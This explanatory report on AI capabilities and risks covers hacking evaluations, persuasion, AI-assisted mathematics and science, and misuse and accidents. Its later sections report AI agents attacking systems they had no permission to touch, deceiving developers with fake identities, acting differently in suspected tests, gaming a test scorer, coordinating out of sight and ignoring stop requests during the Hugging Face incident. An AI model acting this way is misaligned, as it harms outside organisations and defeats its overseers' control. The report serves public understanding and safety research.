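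This helps to settle a dispute about Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which performs about as well on a range of hacking tests and caused no catastrophe when it launched. But safeguards, defenders and a shortage of determined attackers can prevent most of the harm that a very capable model could do. The lack of a catastrophe is also limited reassurance, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations' systems.

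Defenders may still have an advantage because AI has improved less at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, essentially the same as Sol. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

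OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OODA Loop, a model qualifies if it can independently find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target from only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on its own investigation, in which Astra broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. Zero Energy provides independent evidence that the model can carry out an entire attack, though only on a simulated target.

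### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI told the models to attack in Zero Energy, but in a separate test in September 2026 it examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software that it had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models a security task inside a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block such attacks switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

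Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. After AISI clarified the limits in the instructions, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

How often a model completes attacks depends on both how often it tries and how skilled it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed unauthorised attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol. But in Irregular's long scenarios, where both models had permission to attack, Astra also succeeded 2.2 times as often. If the same difference in skill applied in AISI's simulation, Astra would have tried only about twice as often as Sol. This estimate is very rough because the tests differ, but it shows how more skilled models could make loss of control more dangerous even if they were no more willing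 to break rules, because their attacks would succeed more often.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better in most situations and worse in a particular one. Astra may also have detected that AISI's environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this the main limitation of its test, and the same problem could affect a developer's tests. A few days after the model's release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

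### The same skill in fundraising and politics

Charities, political campaigns and fraudsters can all use persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to influence a stranger. In most, the persuader argued for a position on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

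The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

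AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the debaters who had practised against it. This partly supports Narayanan's suggestion that there may be a limit to how persuasive any text can be. He used that suggestion to argue that AI would not far outperform people, but AI can get around such a limit by making many more arguments in the same time.

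The source of that advantage also makes it harder to limit persuasion to good uses. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader who made more false claims. A fraudster therefore loses little by inventing facts rather than doing the checking an honest fundraiser has to do.

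Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. This fading makes lasting mass manipulation less likely, at least from one conversation. It matters less for fraud, because a victim only has to send the money once. Strangers online may also not listen as long as the participants, who had volunteered for paid surveys and typically chatted for 14 minutes.

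### Whether dangerous ability rises with general ability

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of ordinary software tasks. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring whether dangerous and useful abilities grow at the same rate, although task length doesn't measure harm or benefit. Similar trends also don't prove that one ability brings the other, because unrelated things can grow quickly at the same time.

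A comparison between two models from the same company gives more direct evidence.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős conjectures resolved | 0 of 68 | 2 of 68 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |
| Unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | About the same as Astra | 52% |

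Astra improved at both mathematics and most kinds of hacking, so dangerous ability rose with useful ability. But it rose unevenly, and two models from one company aren't enough to establish a general rule. OpenAI may also have given Astra extra training in computer security.

Different companies' models have reached similar levels of hacking ability at about the same time, which suggests that this ability comes largely from general progress in AI rather than special training. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two of the companies' earlier or less capable models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored close together, at 52.4% and 48.6%.

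In its technical account of Zero Energy, quoted by Help Net Security, AISI describes how the two Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools. Scientists and engineers work in the same way. A developer could hardly remove these skills without making the model worse at research, where the maximalist case expects the largest gains.

Dangerous ability in biology depends more on specialised knowledge, which developers can leave out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out biology text that could be put to both beneficial and harmful use before training language models. The models did poorly on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities did not suffer. The effect lasted even when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up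 to 300 million more tokens of text. This is better evidence about cause than any comparison of trends, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

Data filtering may work less well for specialised models that learn directly from DNA and proteins. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a study of such models. Scale AI, which took part, reports that harmful knowledge may remain in a filtered model and that people can recover it with common techniques. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering made protein models safer with little other damage, but that the protection might not survive further training. Filtering can therefore separate useful from dangerous ability in the released model, but perhaps not once someone modifies it.

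Filtering also makes a model less useful to some legitimate users. A model with no information about dangerous viruses can't help a vaccine researcher who studies them, even if its scores on general tests are unchanged. The facts that are easiest to filter out may be the ones these specialists need most.

When developers can't separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones in training, they can still block harmful requests. DSIT reports that AISI's experts took minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, but several hours with a later generation, roughly 40 times as long. They still found some weakness in every system they tested.

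These safeguards work best when the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, open models are about one to one and a half doublings behind. With that lag, even perfect safeguards on the leading closed models would keep a given level of hacking ability from the public for about half a year.

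## The record of AI in research and skilled work

Researchers running controlled trials count AI's failures as well as its successes, but outside trials people mostly report what worked. These reports still matter because they cover projects far larger than any trial's budget would allow. The largest such project so far is a mathematical proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the standard formula for estimating the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million, and similar limits hold however far one counts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes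 that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

AI went from a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof in about three months. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The model failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous bound of 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said then that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in part of the region where the full hypothesis does. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, had never expected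 to see even that result in his lifetime. Levent Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November.

He published it as about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

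- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent programs compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

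The second and fourth checks establish that the code is a valid proof, and the others establish that it proves the intended statement. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so hidden code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

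So nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic to believe the result. The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which Keating calls "vastly more important". The evidence for that version is also good. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, found no errors in a shorter version of the code that includes the generalised result, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

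A rival proof shows how much difference the computer check made. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a proof by Alessandro Masullo, made without AI. It is 940 pages long and took twelve years, according to GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026). Checking such a paper normally takes months. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that people have already found possible problems in Masullo's proof with help from AI.

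### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the approach, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar but easier statement.

Stepanov's method sets an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most ten solutions. Stepanov used derivatives, from calculus, to show that the zeros repeat. Whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so his method does not carry over directly. Alpöge instead uses a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how many the proof needed, Hindustan Times reports.

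Rubinstein divides the basic argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict, much as a whole number divisible by a million must be zero or at least a million in size.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". This is the only detailed account of who did what, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. But he had little to gain personally from giving the model so much credit. If his account is accurate, a specialist chose a promising direction and the AI went further along it than he could. The controlled tests of AI working alone could not have measured that combination.

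### Why nobody fully understands the proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, says that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary written version, and his code is very hard to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contains comments. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

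Volunteers tried to remove the unused code automatically, but could cut only about 8%. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two rewritten versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant for human readers, and the other has about 76,000.

It is still unclear how long the argument would be in ordinary mathematical writing. Alpöge first said that Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. He later said it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Jay used the same figure to estimate that the shortest code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, so that estimate has no sound basis either. Rubinstein's account has reached 265 pages and is incomplete. Two fuller accounts, by other people, run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had completed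 an independent human review by the start of December.

Mathematicians want to understand the proof because they value methods they can reuse. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, says it is too early to tell how much Claude developed new concepts and how much it combined existing techniques. The answer matters for the maximalist case because an AI that only combines known ideas would help much less in fields that lack the right concepts. It can still solve problems for which the ideas already exist, and there may be a great many of those.

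The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether Alpöge should receive it. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute wrote its prize rules "in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal has yet published a full account, so the prize is unlikely before the end of 2028. The delay comes from the institute's procedure and is not evidence of a flaw in the proof.

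People had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. Nobody knows how much longer people would have needed without AI. It might have been ten years or two hundred, so the ratio of the two times, about 1,450, does not measure how much AI sped up the proof. The six weeks also exclude building the model and most of the mathematics it relied on.

### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

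The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether their solutions always remain smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, so a correct proof could qualify for the prize. It would not settle whether solutions can break down without an outside force.

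Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Scientific American (2026) reported that mathematicians would need time to work out how the two proofs differ, and that it is very hard to trace where an AI's mathematical ideas come from.

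Mathematicians received OpenAI's proof more coolly than they later received Alpöge's. According to GeekWeek, critics said that OpenAI had given too little credit to earlier researchers, and people have not yet verified the proof as confidently as Alpöge's. The dispute over credit makes it harder to say how much AI added, since some of the important ideas may have come from people, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

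On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, including the quasi-Riemann result. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A result with a correctly stated Lean proof is almost certainly true, but specialists still have to read the results without one, and reading hundreds would take a long time. In OpenAI's 199-page written account of the quasi-Riemann proof, mathematicians have found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together.

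The count of 722 also leaves out the model's failed attempts, which the controlled test on Erdős's conjectures included. GeekWeek reports that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power to solve famous problems. That suggests that, at least at the frontier of mathematics, the companies are still far from the cheap, abundant intelligence the maximalist case assumes.

Bridson compares mathematics to the canary in the coal mine and expects scientific advances that once seemed decades away to arrive much sooner, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. The comparison fits fields in which most of the work is thinking, but few scientists outside mathematics can check a result entirely on a computer. Yates suggests that producing proofs may no longer be a serious bottleneck in mathematics, which leaves people with the slower job of understanding them.

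### Biology and medicine

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts can be true. Claude may have supplied a step that the group had missed, or one that the group would have reached a few months later. The uplift would be much larger in the first case, but the announcement alone doesn't show which occurred. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but not who would have found them without AI.

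Drug trials provide clearer evidence, because they compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both identified the biological target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

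Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, its psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition, since its developers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at a broader set of drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of the 24 that had completed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate of roughly 40 to 65%. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. The samples are small and predate the current models, but the results fit the theory of bottlenecks. AI seems to help chemists design safer molecules, while the harder problem of choosing a biological target remains mostly unsolved. If first-phase success rises from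 about half to seven-eighths and second-phase success stays the same, about 1.7 times as many drugs would get through both phases, though they would still spend just as long in trials.

### Weather, materials, surveys and ancient scrolls

Weather forecasting is a strong example from the physical sciences. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre says the AI model is up to 20% more accurate on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. Forecasters can check its predictions against the actual weather every day, and they had decades of measurements to train it on.

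New materials are much harder to check, because someone has to make them and test whether they do anything valuable. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used Google DeepMind's GNoME to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of these predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

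In the social sciences, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. They were about as accurate for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the accuracy did not simply come from memorized results. A researcher could use such predictions to choose which experiments to run. They are less useful for finding surprising results, because a model trained on what people have written may miss the cases in which people behave unexpectedly.

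The best-known example from the humanities concerns papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in the year 79. Nobody could unroll them without destroying them. In 2023 three students trained AI to detect traces of ink in X-ray scans of one scroll. This made the letters visible, and scholars then read and interpreted more than 2,000 characters of an unknown philosophical text about pleasure. No other method had recovered so much from an unopened scroll.

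Except for GPT-4, each system in these examples was built for a single task. These single-task systems support the claim that AI can help many fields, but they are weak evidence about what general-purpose AI can do in those fields.

### More papers, fewer topics

Success stories can't show whether a whole field moves faster. To study that question, Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about 5% fewer topics, and there was 22% less engagement among the later papers that cited it.

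The threefold difference does not measure how much AI increases output, because ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The study also covers several decades, so much of the "AI" in it is older machine learning.

A plausible cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so it draws researchers towards established questions. If so, many individual scientists could become faster while science as a whole explored less. The 5% reduction is hard to weigh against the threefold increase in output, because one paper that opens a new field may be worth more than hundreds in an old one.

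Language models have also made papers easier to write, whether or not the research has improved. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After researchers appeared to start using a language model, they posted about a third more papers in fields such as physics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. More sophisticated prose went with a better chance of journal publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for papers written with it.

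Editors and readers have therefore lost a rough sign of quality just as they have more to read. If a field's reviewers could already barely keep up, a third more papers mostly lengthens the review queue. Judging papers becomes the bottleneck instead of writing them, as has happened in mathematics, but these fields have no equivalent of Lean to check the work.

### Programmers write much more code than they release

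Commercial software development shows the same gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase to match.

The speed-up formula from the theory of bottlenecks gives a rough idea of why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, coding would originally have taken up about 36% of the time needed to produce a release. The rest would have gone to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. This is a simplification, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may have little value.

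Poorer code can also cause delays later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and triggered more automatic warnings, which appeared to slow later work. Newer models may write cleaner code, so this result could be out of date.

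AI has affected companies' profits less than their activity. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need several years to reorganise before they profit, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Competition may also force companies to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. The unchanged share is therefore evidence against a rapid business transformation, but it doesn't show that AI produced nothing of value.

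### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies report much larger changes in their own work. All the figures here are self-reported, and the companies benefit commercially if people think their models are powerful.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A share of code is a poor measure of speed, because AI may write the easy parts or write more lines than necessary. In an extreme example of excess length, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than 200 times as long as its compact version.

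Anthropic has since published a measure closer to the question. The company reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. Even if the rating is right, the effect on speed could be modest. If that work had taken 26% of the company's research time and Claude now finished it instantly, research overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude also assists with the rest.

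OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. In the company's own data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Such systems can still save a lot of time, but they do not yet carry out research by themselves.

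### How publicity distorts the record

Companies announce their best results and rarely publish a list of failures. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and announces only the 20 it solves, outsiders can't tell that its success rate was 2%. Small benefits, such as saving a historian an afternoon of work, are also rarely announced. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how reliably AI makes discoveries and understates how often it gives modest help.

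Some announcements of AI discoveries are wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, quickly corrected the claim, explaining that the model had found existing papers he did not know about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new proofs.

In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Prominent economists praised the paper. Outsiders could not check its claim by running a program, and it circulated for about six months before MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data.

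Exaggeration is therefore easiest to expose in the fields with the most impressive results. In mathematics, large gains are now beyond reasonable doubt. In drug discovery, materials and most office work, people should probably discount early announcements, but results there take longer to check, so evidence of real success also comes later. A drug that AI designed in 2026 may not finish its trials until well into the 2030s.

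## The record of accidents and misuse

Companies have more reason to announce a discovery made with AI than a break-in or an accident. Much of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from developers' investigations of their own products, and most of the well-documented cases involve hacking. If risk grows with capability, these cases should have become more serious as models improved, beyond what growth in the number of users would explain.

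### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic noticed the suspicious use in September 2025. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic is highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

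If those percentages refer to working time, and AI's share took almost no time, the same hackers could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller because someone had to check Claude's results. Anthropic says Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a stolen secret.

Several security experts doubted that AI had worked so independently. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the attackers' digital traces, Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler did not believe that the attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else does. Outsiders can't settle the dispute or check Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% because they haven't seen what the attackers asked Claude to do.

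### Later crimes

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger operations in more detail. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of the thefts but not necessarily its account of AI's role in them.

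Criminals used Claude too. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic concludes that people without advanced skills can now carry out sophisticated attacks, which is what Amodei feared. The cases only partly support this. Spies and extortion gangs were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI, and nobody knows how much the attackers in these cases would have stolen without it.

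*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), another study by Anthropic staff, examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each one for risk. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, which fits the idea that AI also helps less skilled attackers. But most of the attackers used Claude to prepare, for instance by writing malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in.

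Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose there are always 100 serious attackers and 100 minor ones. If a company catches all the minor ones but only half the serious ones, 33% of the accounts it bans are serious. If it then learns to catch everyone, the share rises to 50%, even though the attackers haven't changed. The 832 accounts were also only those with enough detail to analyse, so they may not represent the rest.

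Criminals mostly misused less capable models. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, except for one case in which someone illicitly used a model's output to train another. It attributes this to the extra safeguards on those models. Harm from misuse therefore depends on the best model that criminals can use, which may be much less capable than the best model in existence.

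New cases continue to appear, though few come with official findings. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data (Townsend, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, 2026). In October, AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). On 30 October, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, disclosed that an intruder using AI agents had obtained customers' names and email addresses, but it had no evidence that the intruder reached the contents of its investigations (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident*). In December, the AI search company Perplexity reported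 that it had blocked an autonomous agent, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*, 2026).

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The most serious known accident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises, to measure what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of these were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

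METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

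The agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the exercises. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers, and they were looking for clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

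The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

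Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents recognised that they had no permission to attack another company and did it anyway, while others refused to take part. The case fits Yudkowsky's worry about systems that pursue the wrong aim, because persistence at a badly chosen task was enough to cause the attack, without any hostility towards people.

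### How numbers and coordination increased the harm

The theoretical case for faster research relies on many copies of a model working quickly and sharing what they learn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same advantages. More than 50 joined their message board within a few hours of its first message, and three days later hundreds were attacking together. One agent acted as a manager and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Others joined experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

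Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Nobody has repeated the attack with a single agent, so this is a judgement based on the records. It is plausible, because the agents divided the work and built on one another's discoveries, as a good research team does.

The agents also had the weaknesses that economists expect of large research teams. OpenAI describes them blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to stop, which is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "stepping on toes". The mistaken belief about the scorer spread through the group, and hundreds of agents acted on it. In a laboratory, such a mistake would waste computing time, but here it led to a break-in at another company.

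The attack also met no physical bottleneck, since each step took place on a computer. The agents could see almost immediately whether a step had worked. AI does best at research under these conditions, so the speed of the attack is weak evidence of how fast AI could cause harm in biology.

### Accidents in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. In each, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the access on.

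- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into its network.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

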